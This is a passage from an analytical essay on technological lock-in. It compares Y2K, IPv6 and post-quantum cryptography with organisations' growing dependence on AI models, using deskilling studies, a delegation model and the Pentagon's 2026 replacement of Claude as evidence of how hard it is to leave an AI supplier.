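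The comparison between countries is decent evidence that some of the money spent preparing for the year 2000 was wasted, particularly on simple equipment and in small organisations. It is weaker evidence on whether a large American bank could have waited, because the countries relied on computers to very different degrees. Repairing faults as they appear also works only if a few appear at a time, and the date changed in all the bank's systems on the same night.

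### Internet addresses

Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs an address. Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), which the internet's designers published in 1981, uses addresses that are 32 binary digits long. That allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses, slightly fewer than there were people at the time. This seemed ample for a research network of a few hundred computers. Vint Cerf, one of the designers, later said that they also considered much longer addresses, and that he chose 32 digits for what he thought was an experiment. Administrators then gave out addresses generously, including blocks of nearly 17 million to single universities and companies. The central pool of unassigned addresses ran out in February 2011.

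Engineers had seen the shortage coming since the early 1990s. In 1995 they published a successor, IPv6, and in 1998 a revised version that became the basis for its use. Its addresses have 128 binary digits, which is enough for any foreseeable purpose. But a device that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. An IPv4 message has exactly 32 digits of space for the sender's address and 32 for the recipient's, so a longer address does not fit. Any system with longer addresses would have faced this difficulty. The designers planned for every network to run both versions until everyone had IPv6, and then to turn IPv4 off.

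This gave nobody much reason to switch first. A website that used only IPv6 would lose every visitor who had only IPv4, so it still needed an IPv4 address, and adding IPv6 as well meant extra work for little benefit. Meanwhile, engineers stretched the supply of IPv4 addresses with *network address translation*, which lets all the devices in a home or office share one public address. It works with existing equipment and helps whoever installs it right away, and it removed much of the pressure to switch to IPv6.

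By Google's count, a little under half of its users connected over IPv6 in 2025, some 27 years after the revised IPv6 specification. In France, Germany and India the share was around 70% or more, largely because a few big phone and broadband companies there had converted millions of customers at a time. Staying with IPv4 has also become a visible expense. Since February 2024, Amazon's cloud business has charged half a cent an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public IPv4 address.

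ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, was a research network funded by the US Department of Defense. It replaced its basic protocol with IPv4 in little more than a year. In November 1981 its managers published a plan to stop supporting the old protocol on 1 January 1983, and during 1982 they turned that protocol off for a day to warn unprepared sites. Some sites needed a few extra months, but the change went through. The network had a few hundred computers, and its managers could disconnect any that did not comply.

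### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. The recipient can also use the private key to sign a document or a software update so that others can check where it came from. Researchers in the United States published the idea in 1976 and a practical system, RSA, the following year. Web browsers began to use public-key cryptography in the mid-1990s because shoppers needed a safe way to send card numbers to shops they had never dealt with. It then spread to banking, passports, phones, cars and software updates. Organisations often acquired it inside software they bought from others, so many do not know everywhere they use it.

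Chance seems to have played a small part. A mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had secretly worked out essentially the same system as RSA in 1973, which suggests that others would have found it soon enough. By 1978 researchers had an alternative, a system by Robert McEliece that quantum computers are not known to threaten. But its keys were hundreds of times longer, a serious drawback on the computers of the day, and nobody then had a reason to worry about quantum computers.

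That reason came in 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems the common systems depend on. NIST, the American standards institute, published its first three post-quantum standards, designed to withstand such computers, in August 2024. American and British plans at the time set 2035 as the date for completing the change.

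Those dates have since become earlier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an American executive order in 2026 moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google set itself a target of 2029. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of those systems to hurry. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

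Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that explained part of the reason. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods. Both had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

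The new standards may not last for ever either. Earlier that week Anthropic had released separate research on the mathematics behind two of them. The company found no practical way to break them, but Otto quotes it as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto also reports that the NSA, in its advice, puts as much weight on the ability to replace an algorithm as on the algorithm's strength. An organisation with this ability, which security specialists call *crypto-agility*, knows where it uses each algorithm and can change one without stopping work.

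Web browsing has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption, which keeps the contents of a connection secret. A browser and a website start each connection by choosing an encryption method that both support, so a browser can add a new method and still reach sites that lack it. Google's Chrome browser turned it on by default in the spring of 2024. By October 2025, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption. The certificates that prove a website's identity are taking longer to replace, as is equipment that nobody can update.

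Some of the harm may be irreversible. The NSA warns in DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they can store and read if they ever learn how to break the encryption. New cryptography protects later messages but not those already copied. The NSA adds that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

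### Why some escapes were quicker than others

The year 2000 repair had a deadline that nobody could move, so managers who wanted to delay the work knew exactly when they would run out of time. Officials can set deadlines for other changes, but they can also postpone them. In 2005, 2010 and 2020, the US government set targets for its agencies to adopt IPv6, but an agency that missed one still had a working network. Most deadlines for replacing cryptography can also be moved, although so far governments and companies have mainly made them earlier.

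Self-interest also helped with the year 2000 repair, because a firm that ignored the problem would mostly hurt itself, and quite visibly, when its own payroll or invoices failed. Reactor accidents are highly visible too, but much of the harm falls on people who neither own the reactor nor chose its design. When cryptography fails, the victim may never find out that somebody has read the messages.

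Backward compatibility, meaning that new equipment still works with old, probably explains much of why web cryptography changed faster than internet addresses. Post-quantum protection covered more than half of Cloudflare's human traffic about eighteen months after Chrome turned it on by default, while IPv6 took more than 25 years to get close to half of Google's users. The comparison is a little unfair to IPv6, because a few browser makers and large web companies could deliver the new cryptography in software updates, whereas IPv6 needed work by thousands of separate networks. Compatibility can also help an old technology survive. Address translation kept IPv4 in use for decades longer, as windowing did for two-digit years.

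A central authority can break the deadlock when everyone is waiting for someone else to move. ARPANET's managers did so in 1983. Sweden did so in September 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single morning. An order may not be enough without funding, as the slow removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American phone networks suggests.

Authorities can also create lock-in or prolong it. The US Navy gave light-water reactors their initial lead. *Entrapment in large technology systems* uses the history of THORP, a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, to argue that political and institutional commitments can keep an inferior technology going long after its owners should have abandoned it. It adds that close relations between the state and producers make this worse by stopping markets and democratic processes from working properly.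 It recommends paying much more attention to whether a decision can be reversed.

Five cases are too few to separate these influences, especially as they tend to occur together. The year 2000 repair had a fixed deadline, harm that fell on those responsible, and a compatible way to correct the fault. Nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

### What the famous cases leave out

People know about these five technologies because something went wrong with them, or seemed to. Hardly anyone studies a standard that engineers replaced in a year without much trouble, so a list of famous cases makes lock-in look more common and harder to reverse than it is. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls David's keyboard article the paradigm case for the whole subject, even though the evidence of harm in that case is weak. Hossain and Morgan, who ran the experiment with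 competing platforms, think that, given "the dearth of examples", the danger of lock-in exists mostly in the minds of theorists (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

But the shortage of proven examples is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems, because lock-in can stop people from testing the alternative, as with reactors. The record also cannot contain a case of lock-in that ended in human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. Past cases can help estimate how long a difficult replacement takes while institutions still work and people are free to attempt it, but they cannot give the probability of a catastrophe that removes those conditions.

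| Case | Could the early choice easily have gone another way? | Was it worse than an available alternative? | What did escape cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Probably, since rivals were about as fast | Slightly at most, on present evidence | About 100 hours of retraining per person; few bother |
| Light-water reactors | Yes; submarines gave them their lead | Disputed | Decades for a new design; Germany gave up nuclear power instead |
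| Two-digit years | Probably not | Not at first, but yes once programs outlived expectations | Perhaps $300 billion, mostly in the late 1990s |
| IPv4 addresses | Yes; the designers considered longer ones | Yes, in the long run | Still incomplete after more than 25 years |
| Public-key cryptography | Probably not | Not for most uses at the time | Unknown; deadlines now run from 2027 to 2035 |

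## Why is AI software hard to remove once an organisation relies on it?

An organisation can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should. Imagine a European health insurer with 300 claims assessors, who read medical bills and decide what the company will pay. It starts with a trial in which ten of them use an AI model to summarise doctors' letters. If the supplier went out of business during the trial, the ten would go back to reading the letters themselves. The trial goes well, so the insurer lets the model draft decisions and, later, settle small claims without human approval. When assessors retire, the insurer does not replace them. Eight years on, it has 60 assessors and handles 1.2 million claims a year, most of which no person reads.

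By now several things make the AI hard to remove. Some only make it hard to change supplier, while others would remain even if the insurer could switch immediately to any other AI on the market.

### Moving to another supplier

Over the years, the insurer's staff have written hundreds of prompts, the instructions that tell a model what to do, and adjusted each one until the model handled the awkward cases. One prompt might contain a line about bills from the same day because an early version kept rejecting genuine ones as duplicates. Another company's model may not need that line, and it may make mistakes that the prompts don't prevent.

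An insurer that switches to a new AI model can copy its prompts over in an afternoon, but checking whether they still work takes much longer. The insurer has to run the new model on old claims and look into each result that differs from the old model's. If it handles 1.2 million claims a year and the models disagree on just 1% of them, it has 12,000 differences to look into.

The AI also needs access to medical records, the policy database and the payment system. Hospitals, the bank and the insurer's own security team each had to approve a connection, and they would have to do so again for a new supplier. If the current supplier has trained a private version of its model on the insurer's past decisions, the insurer can probably take those decisions to a new supplier but not the trained model. A legal right to move its data would not give it the model.

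Certification can tie an organisation to one version of a system. For example, the EU's AI Act treats AI that sets health insurance prices as high-risk. The provider has to document and assess the system, and assess it again after a substantial modification. A better model may therefore go unused until this work is finished.

All of this takes time and money, but a rival's AI could do the work afterwards. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026 was this kind of replacement, since the Pentagon did not plan to stop using AI.

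Several features of today's AI make it easier to replace than older business software. A company that wanted to leave an accounting system often had to rewrite instructions that only that system could interpret, but any leading model or new employee can follow a prompt written in plain English. AI also usually writes code in common languages such as Python or Java, which no AI company owns and which run without any AI.

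The best model also changes often, which gives customers a reason to keep comparing suppliers. Between March 2024 and November 2025, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each spent time at the top of LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Suppliers retire their old models, so even a loyal customer has to test its prompts on a new one every year or two. An insurer that keeps a good set of test claims can try a rival's model on them at the same time. Organisations therefore get some practice at switching models, an ability similar to the crypto-agility that security specialists recommend.

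These advantages may shrink as AI takes on longer tasks. Schieferdecker's *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how AI agents that develop software use specifications, logs and records of their earlier work to decide what to do next. Schieferdecker expects new path dependencies as AI takes over more of software production, because control over the conditions of that production becomes more valuable. If years of such records exist only in one supplier's format, leaving that supplier means starting again with an agent that can't use them.

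### Rebuilding a staff

Suppose instead that the insurer has to manage without any AI. It needs 300 assessors and has 60.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each experienced assessor can train one newcomer a year and that nobody leaves. The staff then doubles every year, so the insurer goes from 60 assessors to 120 after one year and 240 after two, and reaches 300 during the third. If it had kept only ten assessors, it would reach 300 during the fifth year. If it had kept none, it would have to hire experienced people from elsewhere before it could start, and competitors who had cut their own staff would be looking for the same people.

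In this example, each halving of the number of assessors adds one year to the recovery. Going from 300 to 150 saves 150 salaries, while going from 20 to ten saves only ten. The last few cuts therefore save the least money for each year they add, but a manager who looks only at the salary bill will see them as one more small saving.

The calculation assumes that the remaining assessors can still do the job and teach it. They might not be able to if they have spent eight years approving what a model proposed.

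### Do experts lose skills they stop using?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had 27.6 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

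Something else may have caused the fall. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have had less time for each patient, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients may also have differed in ways the records do not capture.

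*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published criticism, adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. On days with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before they had any AI. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the patients and working conditions had changed.

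*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians get worse at working without AI. A newer Norwegian trial now provides some. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

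| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors might regain lost skill once the AI is gone, which would help any organisation that had to remove it. But the AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also included only six of these doctors, so it cannot rule out a moderate loss. The margin of error for this group ranges from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%.

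Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and neither lasted long enough to measure a loss over decades. Doctors in both countries also kept performing every examination. The insurer's assessors, however, have stopped reading small claims, and we can't infer from the colonoscopy studies how that affects a person's judgement after eight years.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) tries to bridge this gap with a mathematical model in which dependence on AI can become irreversible. Its equations match four sets of data on declining skills, including the Polish one. But for each set, the researchers chose the rate of forgetting that reproduced the decline, so the match is not evidence that forgetting caused the decline. The data cover periods from single sessions to months, and the irreversibility comes from the equations, not from the data.

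A better study would introduce AI to randomly chosen teams at different times, hide known errors in their work, and regularly test them without AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends this design because it could separate lost skill from lower effort or a different mix of cases. The study would have to be large, because in the paper's worked example people's ability to tell faulty work from sound work falls by 0.37 each period, while a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures that ability only to within about 0.8.

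### Do beginners learn less?

An organisation can also lose a skill without anybody forgetting it, if its experts retire and newcomers never learn it. The evidence on this is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. It was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, typically three instead of one,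 and had to fix them. They did the work through Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so they had no obvious commercial motive to find harm.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve people who let it write or repair most of their code averaged below 40%, while another twelve who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning from the start.

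The study measured what people learned in an hour about a library they had no need to know, and it did not test them again later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students on an assignment they had just completed, and again two days later. Those who had worked without AI scored 53% at first and 52% two days later, while those who had used it scored 41% and then 39%. The students with AI had done considerably better on the assignment itself.

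In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved twelve fraction problems with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had used AI got fewer of the last three right and skipped more of them than those who hadn't. Twelve problems are too few for anyone to forget how to work with fractions, so the difference probably reflects effort more than ability. The measured difference may also be too large, because more people seem to have dropped out of the group without AI.

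None of these experiments can measure whether a profession is training fewer experts. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that the data AI companies collect can't either, because it records what people do with AI but not what they could do without it. Fan doesn't claim that AI has reduced skill formation across society, since nobody has measured it. This lack of evidence is worrying because a society usually adapts to new technology by training people to do something new.

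### Code that nobody on the staff understands

The insurer's programmers have used AI to write most of the software that connects its systems. The code runs without AI, but somebody has to update it whenever the law or the product changes.

People understand code written with AI less well than their own, at least at first. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program by themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants were 20% faster with the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. The gap was wider for those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and thought little about the task. The researchers call this shortfall *cognitive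 debt*, because the time saved in writing the code may be lost later when somebody has to correct it.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference with AI agents, which edit the code directly. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent and some with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent built better games faster but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better again because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that head start.

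An organisation may therefore be better off with good code it does not understand than with poor code it understands. These experiments also used programs that one person can read in a few minutes, whereas nobody fully understands a large company's software, even when people wrote all of it. The people who understood a given part have often left. An AI that can explain code is available at any hour and does not leave as employees do. The insurer has a problem only if it loses access to such an AI, or if the AI's explanation contains the same mistake as its code.

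### When everybody else delegates

Competition gives the insurer another reason to keep its AI. If an assessor costs €50,000 a year, going back from 60 assessors to 300 would add €12 million to the annual wage bill, or €10 for every claim, less whatever it saved on AI fees. Customers would have to pay more for a benefit they can't easily see. The insurer could afford it if all its competitors had to rehire assessors too.

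Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this pressure formally. Users can check the AI's work carefully, accept it by default or do something in between. They adjust depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how tiresome the checking is. Because AI writes fluently whether or not it is right, trust can grow while errors go unnoticed.

Hila adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies. The payoff from a way of working is

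U = P(n) / C + r × n

P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people who work the same way, and r is what each person gains from each of those people. The ratio P/C replaces the natural preference in Arthur's model. Hila also lets quality depend on n. As more people delegate without checking, their undetected errors spread into one another's work, and fewer people can still judge the results.

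Hila gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how this can go wrong. Among 100 insurers, each one that checks everything gets a quality of 90 for an effort of 3. Each one that delegates everything makes an effort of 1, and its quality is 75 minus half a point for every insurer that delegates, including itself. Every insurer also gains 0.1 for each insurer that works the same way, including itself.

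| Situation | Quality | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks | 90 | 90/3 + 10 = 40 |
| One insurer delegates while the rest check | 74.5 | 74.5 + 0.1 = 74.6 |
| Everyone delegates | 25 | 25 + 10 = 35 |
| One insurer checks while the rest delegate | 90 | 90/3 + 0.1 = 30.1 |

When everyone checks, a single insurer can nearly double its payoff by delegating. The others have the same incentive, so all of them delegate and each ends up with 35 instead of 40. No insurer gains by going back to checking alone, because its payoff would fall to 30.1. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. Quality also falls from 90 to 25. The effort saved makes up for most of that loss for the insurers, but not for patients whose claims the AI wrongly rejects.

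The last few insurers keep delegating only because they gain from doing as others do. Without that gain, delegation would spread only until its quality fell to 30, where delegating and checking are equally worthwhile, and about ten of the 100 insurers would go on checking. Hila also expects that a minority of careful users may remain, and that audits, penalties or rules about disclosing AI use could change incentives enough to restore checking.

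The paper contains no data. It assumes that quality falls as delegation spreads, and the bad outcome depends on that assumption. In Hila's formula quality falls with every new user, but the text allows it to rise until adoption passes some threshold, which the paper doesn't estimate. Dividing by effort is also a strong assumption, because the payoff then grows without limit as effort approaches zero, however bad the results are. An insurer that patients can sue would still care about bad results, even if they took almost no effort.

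The largest omission is probably improvement in the AI. If each year's models remove more errors than careless use adds, delegating can be the right choice for everyone, and quality may rise even as checking disappears. The insurers would still be losing their ability to notice if quality began to fall.

### What a new supplier would and would not solve

The insurer's ties look quite different depending on whether it wants another company's AI or none at all.

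| Tie | Moving to another supplier's AI | Doing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and workflows | Months of testing | New written procedures for people |
| Data and permissions | New connections and approvals | Access for many more staff |
| Certification | A new assessment | Probably little difficulty |
| Lost staff | Not a problem | Years of hiring and training |
| Lost skills | Not a problem until the AI fails | Retraining, of unknown length |
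| AI-written code | The new AI can read it | It still runs, but few people can change it safely |
| Competitors | No disadvantage | Higher costs, unless everyone gives up AI |

Better AI shortens most of the work in the middle column, because a stronger model needs less careful prompting and can write the new connections itself. Better AI helps little with the right-hand column and may make it worse, because the insurer has reason to keep fewer people as the AI becomes more capable.

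### COBOL and the replacement of old software

COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, shows how AI can loosen one kind of lock-in while adding to another. Banks, insurers and governments still rely on it. Reuters put the total in use at 220 billion lines in 2017, and a 2022 survey for Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, put it at around 800 billion. The old programs mostly work, and few people know how to change them safely. When unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's computers in April 2020, the governor asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. Replacing such a system can be very expensive. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent more than A$1 billion over about five years on a new core banking system.

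AI most obviously helps people work out what the old code does. Morgan Stanley built a tool that turns old programs into plain-English descriptions, which its programmers use to write new programs. In mid-2025 the bank said the tool had processed nine million lines of code since January and saved 280,000 hours of work. Amazon said in 2024 that its AI had upgraded tens of thousands of programs to a newer version of Java, and that its developers had accepted 79% of the changes without editing them. Both companies were reporting on their own tools, and Amazon also sells the one it used. Moving between two versions of Java is much easier than leaving COBOL, but AI models have become far better at programming since then.

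Translating the code is only part of the job, because the new program has to behave like the old one in details that nobody wrote down. COBOL, for instance, normally cuts off extra decimal places unless the programmer specifies rounding. A payment of €2.345 becomes €2.34 in the old program, but a translation that rounds would make it €2.35. Over a million such payments, the difference would be €10,000. To find such differences, a company can run past transactions through both programs and compare every result, and AI can write many of these tests.

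Switching to a new system is a separate risk. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, the data transferred safely, but the system failed under real use and up to 1.9 million people could not get into their accounts. The number of lines of code AI has translated and the hours it has saved are therefore weak evidence that it can end this kind of lock-in. The number of large COBOL systems that their owners have switched off would be stronger evidence.

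Even so, AI makes old software cheaper to replace. The Post Office gave the risk of losing know-how as one of its reasons for staying with Fujitsu, and AI that can read old code reduces that risk.

Suppose the insurer keeps its policies in a COBOL system that only two people understand, both close to retirement. AI translates the system into Java, and the insurer no longer depends on those two. If its other programmers accept the translation without studying it, they will need AI for every later change. They could instead write the tests themselves and, before the two experts retire, ask them about each difference between the old system and the new one. That would take longer, but more people would understand the insurer's software than before.

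## What happened when access to AI models was withdrawn in 2026?

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to give up an AI model that it had built into much of its work. Its experience is some of the best evidence so far on how long it takes a large organisation to leave an AI supplier.

### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the first of the most capable AI models to run on the American military's classified networks. Vincent (2026) explains in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that it got there through a collaboration with Amazon and the data analysis software company Palantir. Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and target weapons.

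Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, as Michigan Public reported in *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), he gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. Anthropic sued. By the end of September, a federal judge in San Francisco had ruled for the company, and an appeals court in Washington had ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

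In March, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that moving off Anthropic's models would be slow. Palantir's Maven software contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model. Developers expected to lose the agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months.

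Many of the people who had to carry out the order did not want to. One contractor called Claude the best model available and complained that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave different answers to the same question. Some staff were slow to comply because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months were up. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to a rival or to leave in a way that would let them return quickly. Expectations mattered much as they do in Arthur's model of competing technologies, because anyone who thought the order would be reversed had a good reason not to spend money on obeying it.

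By September officials were giving a very different account. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the workloads had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. The replacements he named were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and some that anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

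On this account, the whole removal took seven to seven and a half months. Hegseth's six-month deadline fell at the end of August, or on 3 September if counted from the formal designation on 3 March, so the Pentagon missed it by about a month.

On 26 October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was far from clear that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology, and that it was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Their evidence for the struggle comes from press reports from March, when the work had barely begun. A failed removal would also support their argument that the military depends too heavily on technology companies. But Michael and Sankar had reason not to report problems, because Michael was defending his own department's decision and Sankar's company sells Maven.

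The official account is more recent and more specific, and it is probably right about most of the military's systems. It is less convincing on the last tenth, because Michael did not explain what he was counting and the systems an organisation leaves until last are often the hardest to change. Outsiders also cannot check what runs on a classified network.

### Why it took months and not years

If Claude had been removed by October, the Pentagon finished at least four months sooner than Saunders estimated. But he was describing the replacement of one system with another, whereas Maven stayed in place and only its model changed. The Pentagon also sets its own certification rules, so it could speed up certification for a change the defense secretary wanted, which a hospital waiting for an outside regulator could not do.

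The rival models had also improved. In March the contractor thought Claude was clearly better than Grok. In September Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT a lot better than Claude, and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was not an impartial judge, but AI models change a lot in six months, and a customer that has to leave one supplier may find that the others have caught up. He thought it had been a mistake to rely on any single model, because the best model changes so often.

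Palantir probably made the change easier too. Sankar said that people who build AI applications for the Pentagon choose which models to use, and that the ability to switch has driven his company's commercial growth. When software like Palantir's sits between the user and the model, the company that makes it does much of the work of changing models, and the user comes to depend more on that company. As Toh and Mullins point out, Palantir owns Maven, although taxpayers paid to develop it, and the platform holds a vast collection of data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. Maven had already lost an important supplier in 2018, when Google withdrew after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Replacing Palantir would be much harder than replacing Claude, and the events of 2026 did not require it.

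The cost of the removal is unclear. Neither Michael nor Sankar gave a figure, and a change that has no effect on operations can still be expensive. In March, Saunders expected a substantial bill and a loss of productivity. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, but that is what the Pentagon might have paid for Claude, not the cost of removing it. The cost of removal would include work by Palantir and other contractors, and the hours staff spent rebuilding what they already had.

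Some government users ended up with AI tools at work that did less than those they could get elsewhere. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August to GenAI.mil, the military's portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini. Eleven days later, an official said a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Most of that difference may have little to do with Claude. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox, and would have had the same complaint if the portal had offered Claude with those restrictions.

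### A suspension within days of release

The Pentagon chose to leave Anthropic and could keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement. A customer whose access ends for reasons outside its control may not get that time. In June 2026, a US order about foreign nationals led to the suspension of two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users, including Americans.

An order that covers only some users can affect all of them. An online service usually has a customer's email address and payment card details but no record of their citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would miss the many foreign nationals who live in the United States and work for American companies, and it would cut off Americans who are travelling abroad. A supplier that cannot tell which of its users an order covers may have to turn the model off for everyone to comply.

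The suspension was a weak test of dependence because the models were only days old. Users had not had time to write and adjust hundreds of prompts, let alone stop training staff, and most could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before. The same order would do far more damage to an organization that had built its work around a model over several years, as the Pentagon had begun to do with Claude.

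The suspension suggests that a government can interrupt a service that people in other countries rely on without meaning to harm them. The British government later studied what losing access would cost. Any such estimate depends heavily on what people can still use. A British hospital that loses one American model can switch to another, but if it loses all American models at once, it needs a European or Chinese model good enough for the work, or one it has already downloaded.

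### Chinese models in American companies

A model that a company has downloaded is much harder to take away. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and on 20 November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on how American companies use them. Nobody had withdrawn these Chinese models, but the companies' answers to the committees include an estimate of how long it would take to stop using them.

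Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. If a person needed two minutes to write each summary, that work would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day. But if Airbnb lost the model, it might not hire them, and might instead let support staff read the original messages or summarise only the longest cases. Some of the work an AI does exists only because AI made it cheap, so the volume of that work is a poor measure of dependence, for the same reason that adoption rates are.

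The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. It also said that it could switch away from most of what it uses, so six months is its estimate for a hard case. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Because that threshold is low, some of the 25 may be little more than experiments.

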